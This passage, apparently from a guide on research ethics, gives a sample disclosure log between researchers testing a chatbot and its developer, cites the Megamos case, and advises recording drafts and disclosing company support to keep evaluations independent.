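| 7 | The researchers reported the error and announced publication on day 60 | The company confirmed receipt |
| 12 | The company said that it had added a filter | The researchers retested with held-back prompts |
| 30 | The researchers sent the draft | They asked for corrections by day 45 |
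| 41 | The company identified 40 conversations with a trial version | The researchers checked its records and changed the result to 18 of 160 |
| 44 | The company asked them not to name the chatbot | They refused, because parents needed to know |
| 50 | The company asked them to wait for Model B on day 90 | They refused, because waiting would not protect anyone |
| 60 | The researchers published | The company's comment appeared with the paper |

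A log like this would have helped in the Megamos case, where accounts differ on whom the researchers notified and when. According to York University's account, they notified Volkswagen, and only shortly before the conference. Verdult and colleagues say they notified the chip's manufacturer in November 2012.

The log won't include what the researchers chose on their own to leave out to avoid an argument. They can partly solve this by saving the draft from before the company saw it and publishing it with the final paper. If a strong criticism is missing from the final paper, readers can look in the log for a reason.

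The paper should also disclose what the company provided, including money, free access, data and staff time. Readers need to know whether the company could have withdrawn this help and which results depended on it. An evaluator that relies on the company for its next contract may have a lot to lose by annoying it, unlike a university team that pays for its own account.

If a developer offers access only in exchange for the right to approve publication, researchers can decline and test the public product instead. They may miss flaws that can be found only with that access, but they can still warn the company before they publish, since doing so doesn't require a contract.
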